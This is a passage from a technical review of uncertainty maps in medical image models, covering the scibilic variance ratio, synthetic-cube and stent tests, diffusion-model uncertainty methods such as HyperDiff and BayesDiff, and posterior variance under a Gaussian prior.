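An epistemic map alone is a poor detector of abnormal tissue because healthy tissue can also have high epistemic uncertainty. Skin and fat outside the skull, for example, had high uncertainty of both kinds. Reinhold and colleagues reason that the network's predictions also vary more from pass to pass where the data make prediction inherently hard. They therefore divide the epistemic variance by the aleatoric variance at every voxel. They call the result "scibilic" uncertainty, from the Latin for "knowable", because it should pick out tissue that the network could have learned to predict from the right training data.

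Some made-up numbers show how the division works and where it can go wrong:

| Region | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Skin and fat | 20 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar tissue | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar tissue, high predicted variance | 20 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Air around the head | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

Skin and the unfamiliar tissue in the third row both have an epistemic variance of 20, so no cutoff on the epistemic map can separate them. Adding the two variances makes skin look more abnormal, with a total of 420 against 70 for the unfamiliar tissue. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance is 0.05 for both skin and ordinary brain but 0.4 for the unfamiliar tissue, so the cutoff of 0.15 that Reinhold and colleagues used would catch it. At that cutoff, the aleatoric variance is still almost seven times the epistemic variance,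 so epistemic uncertainty need not dominate in a flagged voxel.

In the fourth row, the epistemic uncertainty is just as high, but the ratio falls below the cutoff because the variance head also predicts higher variance for the new tissue. Similarly, the aleatoric map for Tanno and colleagues' tumour patient was bright across the tumour's core, so dividing by it would have dimmed the region that the epistemic map had marked.

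The last row is a false alarm caused by a small denominator. The network predicted relatively low aleatoric uncertainty in the image background, so even trivial disagreement there could produce a high ratio.

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) applies the ratio outside medical imaging, to images altered to fool a classifier.

### The cube test

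Reinhold and colleagues created abnormalities with known outlines by setting every voxel to zero inside a block 40 voxels on each side. They placed a block at five random positions in each of the five held-out healthy brains, which gave 25 test images. At their resolution, the block measures 28 × 28 × 40 mm, about the volume of a table-tennis ball.

They scored the result with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the marked region and the true one, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 1. The cube contains 64,000 voxels, so if the detector marked 60,000 voxels and 48,000 of them were inside the cube, the Dice score would be 96,000/124,000, or 0.77.

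To calculate the detection rate, they kept only the largest connected group of voxels above the cutoff. A cube counted as found if its overlap with this group, divided by the total space the two cover, exceeded a chosen level. In the example, this ratio is 48,000/76,000, or 0.63.

Reinhold and colleagues plot both scores as curves over a range of thresholds, quote no single value, and call the results encouraging. The cutoff of 0.15 was the best one for these cubes, and they used it to compute the detection rate on the same 25 images, which makes the rate somewhat optimistic. Keeping only the largest group suits this test because each scan has exactly one abnormality, but in multiple sclerosis it would discard every lesion but one.

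The bigger problem is that the cube is conspicuous. It has straight edges and no noise, while real CT images of the brain are noisy everywhere. A few lines of code would find every cube by searching for blocks of identical values, without a neural network. A tumour or an old stroke, by contrast, has the same noise as the tissue around it and may differ only slightly in brightness.

The absence of noise could also affect the ratio directly. If the variance head predicts low variance in the cube, as it does in other perfectly smooth areas, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises without any extra disagreement. In the companion paper, Reinhold and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty on its own, using a network trained on 15 people, and found it was higher inside the cubes than in the rest of the brain. So disagreement did increase, but this could still be a response to extreme input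 values, which the cyst experiment could not rule out either.

*Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* (2021) describes a similar test with a better control. The test compares uncertainty maps for each image with and without an added silhouette of a dove, subtracting one map from the other. This largely cancels out the effects of ordinary edges and noise. For all three methods tested, the change in uncertainty correlated with the dove's position. However, the score uses the absolute change, so a fall in uncertainty would count as much as a rise. The paper also notes that this subtraction is impossible in practice, when there is no copy of the scan without the unfamiliar object.

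### The one real patient

The patient with the abnormal occipital lobe is more informative than the cubes in one respect, because the abnormality was real. The scan also came from the same scanner as the training data, whereas a difference in scanners complicated Tanno and colleagues' tumour and multiple sclerosis results.

In this patient's scan, both the plain U-Net and the dropout network drew part of the occipital lobe incorrectly, though the cyst's bright interior was accurate. The occipital error looked plausible in the translated image, and only the epistemic map, which was bright there, revealed it. A radiologist would want the map to mark this kind of error.

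But there was only one patient, and nobody had outlined the abnormality, so Reinhold and colleagues could judge the map only by eye and couldn't calculate a Dice score or count false alarms. They also didn't add patients with similar abnormalities to the training set to see whether the region would darken on the map. The result is consistent with missing examples causing the uncertainty, but unusual brightness or texture would also explain it.

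### More training data and more noise

In the companion paper, Reinhold and colleagues also tested whether each kind of uncertainty responds to its supposed cause. They trained networks on scans from 3, 5, 15 and 45 people and applied them to the held-out healthy scans. Average epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. They then added random noise to the test scans, with standard deviations of 10 to 50, and the 45-person network's average aleatoric uncertainty rose with the noise.

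The first result conflicts with Tanno and colleagues' finding that uncertainty from fixed-rate dropout hardly changes with the amount of training data. Reinhold and colleagues also used a fixed rate, but the two studies differ in task, network and range of training-set sizes, any of which could explain the conflict.

Neither test shows that the two maps measure different things. The paper reports how epistemic uncertainty changes with training-set size and how aleatoric uncertainty changes with noise, but not epistemic uncertainty against noise or aleatoric uncertainty against training-set size. Two maps that rose and fell together would pass both tests. The scibilic ratio loses its purpose if its numerator and denominator measure nearly the same thing, as they did in Ou and colleagues' contrast-enhanced CT experiment.

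The extra training subjects were all healthy, as in Tanno and colleagues' experiment, so the result doesn't show whether training on examples of a lesion would reduce uncertainty about it.

### Simulated lesions, a liver tumour and two kidneys

Other groups have tried objects closer to real disease than a cube. Upadhyay, Sudarshan and Awate (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware GAN with Adaptive Loss for Robust MRI Image Enhancement*, trained a network on 250 healthy people to turn T1-weighted MRI into T2-weighted MRI, in which fluid looks bright. They then added simulated lesions, with outlines from real brain tumours, to test scans. They also added the lesions to the correct T2-weighted images so they could measure the error.

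Their uncertainty map adds a predicted variance to the spread over 50 dropout passes. The predicted part comes from a scale α and a shape β at each pixel:

σ² = α² Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When β = 2, the distribution is a bell curve with variance α²/2. When β = 1, the variance is 2α², four times as large, because a lower β means heavier tails and more frequent large errors. Inside the lesions, β was much lower than elsewhere, and both the error and the total uncertainty were high.

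So a variance head can react to something absent from its training data, but the reaction was not specific to lesions. Average β also fell from 1.12 to 0.91 as Upadhyay and colleagues added noise to scans without lesions, and the uncertainty map highlighted the edge of the skull and the folds of the brain as well as lesions.

The clearest map in the paper is misleading as evidence that uncertainty can find lesions. Upadhyay and colleagues kept the uncertainty only at pixels where the true error exceeded 0.17 and set the rest to zero. In a hospital the true error is unknown, because calculating it requires the T2-weighted image that the network is meant to replace. The mask also removes any false alarms at pixels with small errors, so the map can't show how well uncertainty alone would have found the lesions. The researchers show two slices and report no detection score.

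*Uncertainty-Aware Self-supervised Neural Network for Liver T1ρ Mapping with Relaxation Constraint* (Huang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing rarity itself. It used a network to estimate T1ρ, a decay time of the MRI signal that changes in liver disease. The data came from 52 patients with fatty liver disease, and the epistemic uncertainty map came from 20 dropout passes. The map showed high uncertainty over a bright square that the researchers pasted into a liver image. It also showed higher uncertainty over one patient's liver tumour than over the surrounding liver, and the training data contained no lesions of that kind.

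That patient's slice came from near the lower edge of the liver, where the training set had few images. Both kidneys were in view, and they also showed high uncertainty. This is a false alarm for a disease detector, but it supports the claim that uncertainty maps show what was missing from the training data. It is more interesting evidence than the pasted square because the kidneys are real and healthy.

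The kidneys may also have been bright partly because the signal there was less reliable. Huang and colleagues adjusted the scanner to keep its magnetic field even over the right side of the liver, which left it less even elsewhere. Their epistemic maps also highlighted image artefacts and fine detail in ordinary scans. One slice isn't enough to tell how much of the brightness came from unreliable signal and how much from the kidneys being rare in the training data.

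### Whole images of the wrong kind

A network should find it easiest to signal unfamiliarity when the entire input is wrong. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, trained a CycleGAN, a translator that learns from unpaired images by translating there and back, on brain MRI. They then gave it brain CT scans and photographs of faces. The AUROC measures how well uncertainty ranked these inputs above ordinary brain MRI:

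| Method | CT, epistemic | CT, aleatoric | Faces, epistemic | Faces, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Flipout | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DropConnect | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Flipout gives each weight a random spread, and DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of units.

Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that epistemic uncertainty can detect inputs of the wrong kind and that aleatoric uncertainty mostly cannot, but their results support this only weakly. With Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic uncertainty did well on CT, but aleatoric uncertainty scored just as high. The ensemble did no better than guessing on faces. DropConnect tended to assign less uncertainty to faces than to the brain scans the model was trained on, so a warning system based on it would have been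 more likely to flag a brain scan than a face.

They rescaled the uncertainty values to a common range before the analysis, which could have distorted the comparison if they rescaled each dataset separately. Even so, the results are discouraging for an easy task. Small abnormalities are probably harder to detect. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) cites a brain MRI experiment in which artefacts confined to one area were harder to detect than those affecting the whole image, although that experiment used reconstruction error instead of uncertainty.

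### Uncertainty compared with reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is the usual way to find abnormalities with a model trained only on healthy scans. The model learns to reproduce healthy brains, so when given a brain with a tumour, it should output a healthier-looking version. Subtracting this version from the input reveals the tumour. Reinhold and colleagues used uncertainty instead because they considered reconstruction error a poor detector. They call their method competitive with the best available, but they describe no test of another method on their cubes.

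The field has mostly stayed with reconstruction error, the difference between a scan and its reconstruction. In *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies that appeared from 2018 to December 2025, most of which rely on this error. The CT-to-MRI translator is not among the 33. They discuss uncertainty as a future addition that might reduce false alarms, not as a replacement for reconstruction error.

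The review by Mahé and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much harder real disease is to detect than a cube. When researchers fixed the threshold without using the test images, Dice scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 for brain tumours and from 0.15 to 0.33 for strokes. Many multiple sclerosis scores were below 0.30. Ten of the 28 studies that reported Dice scores had tuned the threshold on the test images, as Reinhold and colleagues did with their cubes. Mahé and colleagues also warn that artificial abnormalities may inflate results.

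Reconstruction has its own weakness, which the review calls the reconstruction paradox. A sufficiently capable model may learn to copy its input, tumour included, so the subtraction shows nothing. A CT-to-MRI translator can't copy its input, because its output has to be a different type of image. But it can still apply a rule learned from healthy tissue so consistently that all 50 passes agree on the wrong answer.

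Research on driving scenes suggests that the two approaches fail in different cases. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) deals with networks that label each pixel as road, car and so on. When the network confidently mislabels an unknown object or blends it into the background, uncertainty is low and doesn't reveal the object. Rebuilding the photograph from the labels and comparing it with the original can reveal the mistake. The comparison fails when the labels on the object are noisy, because the rebuilt image is then too poor to compare.

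According to Mahé and colleagues' review, detection can become significantly worse if as little as 3% of the supposedly healthy training scans contain disease. The finding concerns reconstruction methods, but it is what one would expect if the absence of diseased examples were producing the signal. In a training set of 45 people, 3% is one or two people with undetected disease.

*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) presents uncertainty maps for faster MRI scans, which take fewer measurements and use a network to fill in the rest. In an abnormal brain, the uncertain regions closely matched the diseased ones. To flag abnormalities, the paper shows only the regions whose uncertainty exceeds the highest level found at fourfold acceleration, a speed that an earlier study had judged clinically acceptable. Faster scans can exceed that level just because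 they take fewer measurements, so a flagged region may reflect scan speed as well as unfamiliar tissue.

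## A diffusion model for CT scans that meets stents it never saw

Most of the real abnormalities in the experiments so far came from a single patient each. The October 2026 study by Ou and colleagues included 18 patients with vascular stents, metal mesh tubes that doctors place inside blood vessels to support them. The training data contained no stents. Ou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether uncertainty reveals mistakes in generated anatomy, but their smaller stent test bears directly on the claim that uncertainty shows what was missing from the training data.

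### The model

The model turns an ordinary CT scan into one with contrast. It is meant for patients with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery. Clot often lines the bulge, and blood flows through the remaining channel, called the lumen. Clot and blood look almost the same on an ordinary CT scan, so hospitals inject an iodine-based agent that makes the blood bright. The agent can harm the kidneys and cause allergic reactions, so a generated contrast scan would be useful if it showed the lumen in the right place.

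The design comes from *AortaDiff* (Ou, Bi and colleagues, 2025). During training, the software adds random noise to real contrast scans, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the matching ordinary scan. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. Ou and colleagues used ten steps of a procedure called DDIM, in which the starting noise is the only source of randomness. Let the noisy image xₜ be a mixture, αₜ times a clean image plus σₜ times noise, and let εₜ be the noise that the network predicts. One step is then

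xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ · (xₜ − σₜεₜ)/αₜ + σₜ₋₁εₜ

The fraction is the current estimate of the clean image. The last term adds back a smaller amount of noise for the next step.

The network also outlines the lumen in a second output. The model generates only the aorta. At every step, the software overwrites the rest of the image with the original scan, so the uncertainty map is informative only inside the aorta. The training and validation data came from 244 patients in an Oxford aneurysm study and contained no stents. Another 20 patients from that study supplied 1,316 test slices.

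### Generating 400 images of the same slice

Five of the six uncertainty methods generate 400 images for each input and measure how much the images vary at each pixel. These five methods differ in what they change from one image to the next.

Repeated sampling changes only the starting noise, not the input or the weights, so the variance measures the spread of contrast images that one trained model can produce for this scan. This is the aleatoric part in the law of total variance. The method doesn't represent uncertainty about the weights. If the scan doesn't show where clot ends and blood begins, some of the 400 images will have a wide lumen and others a narrow one. A stent might also increase the spread, or all 400 images might contain the same error.

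Test-time augmentation changes the input by rotating the scan, rescaling it and widening the box around the aorta, in 400 different combinations. The model translates each version, then the software moves the results back to the original position and computes the variance at each pixel. The resulting map measures how much the output depends on rotation, scale and box size, which should make no difference.

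Monte Carlo dropout switches off half the units in some blocks of the network. Ou and colleagues used 20 random seeds, each fixing one set of dropout masks, and generated 20 images per seed. For the ensemble, they trained four models separately and generated 100 images with each.

In both cases, images from a single model differ because of the starting noise, and the models' average images differ because of the weights. Ou and colleagues take the variance over all the samples, so their dropout and ensemble maps mix the two sources of variation. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, warn that this kind of variance makes it hard to tell a lack of knowledge from random sampling. Dropout, the ensemble and repeated sampling also all include variation from the starting noise, so if all three respond to stents, they are not three independent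 pieces of evidence.

### HyperDiff

Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, introduced HyperDiff under the name HyperDM. The network that generates the weights, called a hypernetwork, takes eight random numbers and outputs a full set for the diffusion model. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw eight random numbers and feed them to the hypernetwork.
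2. Install the resulting weights in the diffusion model.
3. Measure how well the diffusion model predicts the noise added to a training image.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the error.

After training, each new draw gives a new set of weights, which serves as another member of an ensemble. Chan and colleagues argue that the sets won't all be identical, because many settings fit the training data about equally well, especially when data are scarce. Their loss has no term that rewards variety, though, so this isn't guaranteed. The method did work on a toy problem, a noisy sine curve, where the epistemic estimate fell about a hundredfold as the training set grew from 100 to 800 points.

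Ou and colleagues generated 20 sets of weights and 20 images from each set. The variance among images from the same set gives the aleatoric map, and the variance between the sets' average images gives the epistemic map. The reported results use the epistemic map, which makes HyperDiff the only one of the five sampling methods that tries to isolate uncertainty about the weights.

### BayesDiff

BayesDiff calculates a variance instead of comparing hundreds of finished images. Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, take a model that is already trained and treat only the weights of its last layer as uncertain. They use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution of plausible weights with a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve's width depends on how fast the training loss rises when a weight moves. Close to its trained value ŵ, the loss for a single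 weight w is roughly

loss(w) ≈ constant + ½h(w − ŵ)²

where h is the curvature. Reading the loss as a negative log probability gives a bell curve with variance 1/h. With h = 400, the standard deviation is 0.05. A weight that hardly affects the loss has a small h and therefore a wide curve.

The last layer only computes weighted sums, so bell curves on its weights give a bell curve on the predicted noise at each pixel. BayesDiff then has to carry the variance of that noise through the denoising steps. The DDIM step has the form xₜ₋₁ = a·xₜ + b·εₜ, with a = αₜ₋₁/αₜ and b = σₜ₋₁ − aσₜ, so

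Var(xₜ₋₁) = a² Var(xₜ) + 2ab Cov(xₜ, εₜ) + b² Var(εₜ)

The covariance appears because the predicted noise depends on the current image. To estimate it, the software draws random versions of xₜ and runs the network on each one. Ou and colleagues use 100 versions per step.

In an invented example of a single step, α rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and σ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so a = 1.33 and b = −0.47. If Var(xₜ) is 0.03, the covariance is 0.01 and Var(εₜ) is 0.02, the three terms are 0.053, −0.012 and 0.004, which add up to a new variance of 0.045. The variance starts at zero because the starting noise is known, and its value after the last step is the uncertainty map.

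Gupta and colleagues object that BayesDiff measures the total variability of the output instead of epistemic uncertainty. This objection applies best to procedures that add fresh noise at every step. DDIM doesn't add this noise, so its variance comes only from the weights in the last layer. Their second objection, that the method ignores uncertainty in all the earlier layers, is more serious here. In one of their toy tests, the training data formed nine clusters, and BayesDiff gave low uncertainty to generated points that fell in the empty space between them.

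In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues tested BayesDiff on generated photographs. The most uncertain images mostly had cluttered backgrounds, and the least uncertain had plain ones. Discarding the most uncertain sixth improved the quality of the rest little more than discarding images at random. Kou and colleagues had already found that their BayesDiff maps were brighter along the contours of objects.

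### How Ou and colleagues define an error

Ou and colleagues compare outlines of the lumen, because a generated scan can closely match the real one in brightness and still show the lumen in the wrong place. A pixel is wrong if only the model's outline or only the expert's includes it in the lumen.

The outline comes from the network's second output, while the uncertainty comes from the generated image, so the test makes sense only if the two outputs agree. To check this, Ou and colleagues ran three separately trained outlining networks on the generated images. Each matched the model's own outline with an average Dice score of 0.95. Poor alignment between the ordinary and contrast scans would also create false errors, so the team split the slices by alignment quality and found that the pixel AUROCs changed by at most 0.03.

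Besides AUROC, the paper uses sparsification curves, which show how the Dice score changes as one removes the most uncertain pixels. Suppose the model's outline and the expert's each contain six pixels and share five. The Dice score is 10/12, or 0.83. Removing one of the two unshared pixels raises it to 10/11, or 0.91. Removing a shared pixel lowers it to 8/10, or 0.80, and removing a pixel outside both outlines changes nothing. A good uncertainty map marks the unshared pixels as the most uncertain, so the curve climbs early.

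The best possible curve, called the oracle, comes from removing pixels in order of their true error. The area between the two curves is called AUSE. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced this measure because each model has its own errors and therefore its own oracle, which makes the raw curves hard to compare. A perfect map has an AUSE of zero, but *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) notes that there is no clear upper limit. AUSE is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods on the same task.

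### Finding errors in ordinary patients

Ou and colleagues scored both individual pixels and superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Across the patches, they correlated each patch's average uncertainty with its proportion of wrong pixels.

| Method | Pixel AUROC | Pixel AUSE (lower is better) | Patch rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.830 | 0.028 | 0.65 |
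| HyperDiff | 0.815 | 0.049 | 0.64 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.809 | 0.035 | 0.60 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of four | 0.689 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| BayesDiff | 0.493 | 0.170 | −0.24 |

Repeated sampling does almost as well as the best methods, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Most errors in these patients are probably where the ordinary scan leaves the edge of the lumen ambiguous, and a method can find those errors without estimating epistemic uncertainty.

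The ensemble did worse than repeated sampling from one model, so disagreement among its four members seems to have made the map less accurate. Chan and colleagues offer a possible reason. When they placed an artificial hot spot on a weather map and used four or fewer sets of weights, the epistemic map showed too little uncertainty around the hot spot and too much elsewhere.

HyperDiff's AUSE is worse than its AUROC suggests because it gave some of the wrong pixels very low uncertainty. The AUSE calculation removes the most uncertain pixels first, so these wrong pixels remain until almost all the others are gone and lower the end of the curve. Averaging over patches hides the problem, since the pixels around them usually have high uncertainty.

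BayesDiff did no better than chance at identifying wrong pixels, and the patches it marked as most uncertain tended to contain fewer errors. Ou and colleagues attribute this to its restriction to the last layer. Its tendency to assign high uncertainty to contours may also contribute. The aorta's outer wall is a strong contour in the input, while the border between blood and clot, where the outlines tend to be wrong, is almost invisible.

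For whole images, Ou and colleagues counted a slice as failed if its Dice score fell below a chosen level. Dropout, repeated sampling, test-time augmentation and the ensemble all detected severe failures (Dice below 0.65) with an AUROC above 0.9. They were much worse at ranking good images. HyperDiff did best at that, but even after the most uncertain 95% of images were removed, the average Dice of the rest was only about 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the model without filtering.

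### The stent test

The scans with stents came from a separate collection. After quality checks, it included scans from 61 patients: 21 from Opole in Poland, 18 from Leicester, 17 from Heraklion, 3 from São Paulo and 2 from Bruges. Of the 5,950 slices, 1,575 contained stents, from 18 patients.

Ou and colleagues reduced each map to one number and tested whether it ranked slices with stents above slices without. For that number, they tried the mean, the maximum, the 90th percentile and the highest average within a small window.

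| Method | Mean | Maximum | 90th percentile | Highest local average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble of four | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperDiff | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| BayesDiff | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Every method except BayesDiff scored between 0.75 and 0.85. Scores in this range are useful for sending doubtful scans to a radiologist, but far too low to rely on alone.

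Test-time augmentation or repeated sampling, which both keep the weights fixed, had the top score in every column, though dropout tied once. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that stents raise uncertainty because the training data left the weights undetermined. If that were the reason, methods that vary the weights should do best. HyperDiff, the sampling method designed most directly to measure epistemic uncertainty, came last of the five in three columns. The differences are small, but there is no sign that epistemic uncertainty has a special role in detecting the stents.

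BayesDiff's scores are also odd because its mean is useless but its maximum reaches 0.82, about as good as the rest, even though its map can't find errors. Extreme input values could explain this, as they could for the cyst and the zeroed cubes. Metal is far brighter than tissue on CT, and a few extreme values entering BayesDiff's last layer could produce a very high peak. A simple search for very bright pixels inside the aorta would be a good comparison, but Ou and colleagues don't report one.

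The paper compares uncertainty with only one other detector, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the nearest training images. That detector scored 0.43 to 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means that slices with stents tended to be a little closer to the training data than slices without. This may be because the features mostly describe the rest of the picture, such as the patient's build, and a stent occupies only a small part of a slice. Uncertainty did much better, but the baseline is so weak that beating it shows little.

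### Uncertainty beside the stent

Ou and colleagues show two patients with stents in detail. In both, uncertainty was concentrated where the generated anatomy differed from the real contrast scan. They note that the highest uncertainty was not necessarily on the stent.

This makes sense because a stent shows up clearly on an ordinary CT scan and looks much the same after an injection of contrast, so the model can get the metal roughly right by copying it. It is harder to predict where the blood is around the stent, and an unfamiliar object can easily disturb that prediction. The uncertainty then appears where the stent has affected the prediction, which may be some distance from the stent itself.

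The result counts against the literal claim that the map is bright on the object missing from the training data. It supports the weaker claim that the object makes the map brighter somewhere in the slice. A map of likely errors is arguably more useful to a doctor than a map of unfamiliar objects, but someone using the map to work out what the training data lacked could easily pick the wrong thing. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and the study has no score for how well uncertainty locates the stents.

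Chan and colleagues got a different result with metal implants. Their network rebuilt CT slices from a few X-ray views, and they inserted implants along the spine in one image. The epistemic maps of HyperDM and of a ten-model ensemble highlighted the implants. In this test the network had to reconstruct the metal itself from a poor-quality input, so errors and uncertainty would naturally appear there.

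Dropout missed the implants, even though it was among the better methods in Ou and colleagues' study. The two results don't really conflict, because the studies tested different things. Chan and colleagues looked only at epistemic uncertainty and where it appeared in one image, while Ou and colleagues used the total variance only to detect whether a slice contained a stent. The dropout rates also differed, at 0.3 and 0.5.

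### HyperDiff's two nearly identical maps

HyperDiff's aleatoric and epistemic maps have a correlation of 0.962. Only the epistemic map should reflect missing data, so this high correlation makes it even harder to attribute the stent result to missing data.

Part of the similarity may come from aleatoric variance leaking into the epistemic map, as in Tanno and colleagues' calculation. At a given pixel, let E be the true variance between sets of weights and A the variance within a set. With 20 independent images per set, the calculated epistemic value is about

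E + A/20

Suppose E is 1 at two pixels, and A is 100 at one and 400 at the other. The epistemic map will show 6 and 21, even though uncertainty about the weights is the same at both. If E is small compared with A/20 across most of the aorta, the epistemic map will be roughly the aleatoric map divided by 20, and the two will rank pixels in almost the same order.

Chan and colleagues generated 100 images per set, which reduces the leak to A/100. Ou and colleagues could correct for the leak on average by subtracting A/20. Starting every set from the same 20 noise images would also remove much of it, but they don't say whether they did this. The correlation could instead arise because the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together in this task, for instance because a blurred border is both ambiguous and hard to learn. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. They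 also give no separate figure for slices with stents, where the maps should differ most.

### Hospitals, disease and the number of patients

All the slices in the stent test came from the external collection, so a difference between Oxford and everywhere else can't explain the result. But the external hospitals also differ from one another in scanners and protocols, and Ou and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 patients with stents came from each. If most came from one hospital whose scans were noisier or used different settings, the uncertainty could reflect the hospital rather than the stents. The feature-distance result is weak evidence against this, since scans from an unusual scanner should look further from the training data, and the slices with stents did not.

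Disease is a more likely confounder. Doctors use stents to repair aneurysms, so these patients probably had more advanced disease than many of the others. A repaired aorta also has an unusual shape, with blood running through the narrow stent, which often splits into two branches, and clot filling the rest of the bulge. The model might perform poorly on that anatomy even if the metal were invisible. Uncertainty also detected failed images in the external collection, with an AUROC above 0.8 for dropout at most thresholds. If slices with stents fail more often, a measure that detects failures will also detect stents. Comparing slices with and without stents at the same Dice score would show whether uncertainty still distinguishes them.

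The size of the aorta could also affect the scores. The maximum of a map tends to rise with the number of pixels it covers, even if its pixels are no more uncertain than usual, so a large aneurysm would score higher than a small one. All six methods did better with the maximum than with the mean. But size can't fully explain the results, because five methods still reached 0.75 to 0.80 with the mean, which doesn't grow with area in this way.

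Metal may also affect the whole slice through the preprocessing. The software in the *AortaDiff* paper limits CT values to between −1,000 (air) and 1,000, then rescales each slice so that its lowest value becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1. In a slice that contains air and whose densest bone is at 800, soft tissue with a CT value of 40 enters the network as 0.16. If a stent that reaches 1,000 is added, the same tissue enters as 0.04. Ou and colleagues reused the earlier model's configuration, so the network may have been reacting partly to a change in brightness across the slice. This scaling also varies between training slices, which makes a large effect less likely.

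The result is less certain than it would be with 5,950 independent slices, because the slices come from only 61 patients. Each patient with a stent supplied an average of 88 slices showing one, and neighbouring slices are so similar that the *AortaDiff* preprocessing kept only one in three. If all the slices were independent, the standard formula would give the AUROC of 0.80 a 95% margin of error of about ±0.014. Counting each patient once, 18 with stents and 43 without, increases the margin to about ±0.13. The true margin lies somewhere between. Even with the wider margin, 0.80 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the association with stents is probably real. But the five methods' scores all lie within 0.10 of each other, so ranking them would be unwise, although testing them on the same slices makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

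Nearly all the slices without stents must also have come from other patients. The collection averages about 98 slices per person, so if the 18 patients with stents were typical, they contributed only around 180 of the 4,375 slices without stents. The test therefore compares people who have stents with people who don't, including any other differences between the two groups.

Slices above or below the stent in the same scan would make a better comparison because they come from the same patient, hospital and scanner, though their anatomy would still differ. As with the tumour patient, the decisive test would be to add scans from some of these patients to the training set and check whether uncertainty falls on the other patients' stent slices but not elsewhere.

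## Reconstructing images that the learned prior does not cover

The stent experiment used a network trained on pairs of scans, so its weights combined what images usually look like with how to read the input. Many reconstruction methods separate the two, using a generative model trained only on images as the prior and a formula to describe the scanner. The uncertainty map then has an exact mathematical definition, and for simple priors one can work out by hand how it responds to an image the prior doesn't cover.

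### Posterior variance

These methods start from the equation

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and A is a known matrix that describes the instrument. In CT, each measurement is the total X-ray absorption along one line through the body, so each row of A adds up the pixels on that line. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, many different images fit y equally well, and the prior decides how plausible each one is. Bayes' rule combines the two sources of information:

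p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The left side is the posterior, the distribution of images that remain plausible after the measurement. To make a map, the software draws many images from the posterior and computes the variance at each pixel, called the posterior variance.

The generative model's weights stay fixed, as they did in Ou and colleagues' repeated sampling, so the map does not capture epistemic uncertainty about the weights. It measures how much the image could still vary given the prior and the measurement, assuming the prior is right.

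### A Gaussian prior

Suppose the prior is a bell curve in many dimensions with mean m and covariance Σ, and each measurement has noise variance σ². Apart from a constant,

−log p(x | y) = ½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) + ‖y − Ax‖²/(2σ²)

This is quadratic in x, so the posterior is also a bell curve. The quadratic terms add up to ½xᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + AᵀA/σ²)x, and the covariance is the inverse of the matrix in the middle:

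posterior covariance = (Σ⁻¹ + AᵀA/σ²)⁻¹

The measurement y is not in this formula because it appears only in terms of the log posterior that are linear in x or constant, which can shift the centre of the posterior but not change its width. A hospital could therefore compute the variance map before scanning a patient, and the map would be the same for a healthy patient as for one with a tumour.

Suppose an image has a single pixel. Its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scanner measures it directly with noise variance 1. For a measurement y, the posterior mean is y/2, and the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 whatever y is. A measurement of 0 gives an estimate of 0, and a measurement of 10 gives an estimate of 5. If the pixel's true value is 10, the second estimate is off by about seven posterior standard deviations, and the uncertainty map does not show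 the error.

The probability density of the measurement, p(y), shows how unexpected the measurement is. Before the scan, the prior and the noise together predict that y has mean 0 and variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and a value of 10 is about seven standard deviations from the mean. The density at 10 is e⁻²⁵ times the density at 0, a ratio of about 1 to 70 billion. Statisticians call p(y) the evidence, and a reconstruction program can produce its variance map without calculating it.

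### A prior with two kinds of image

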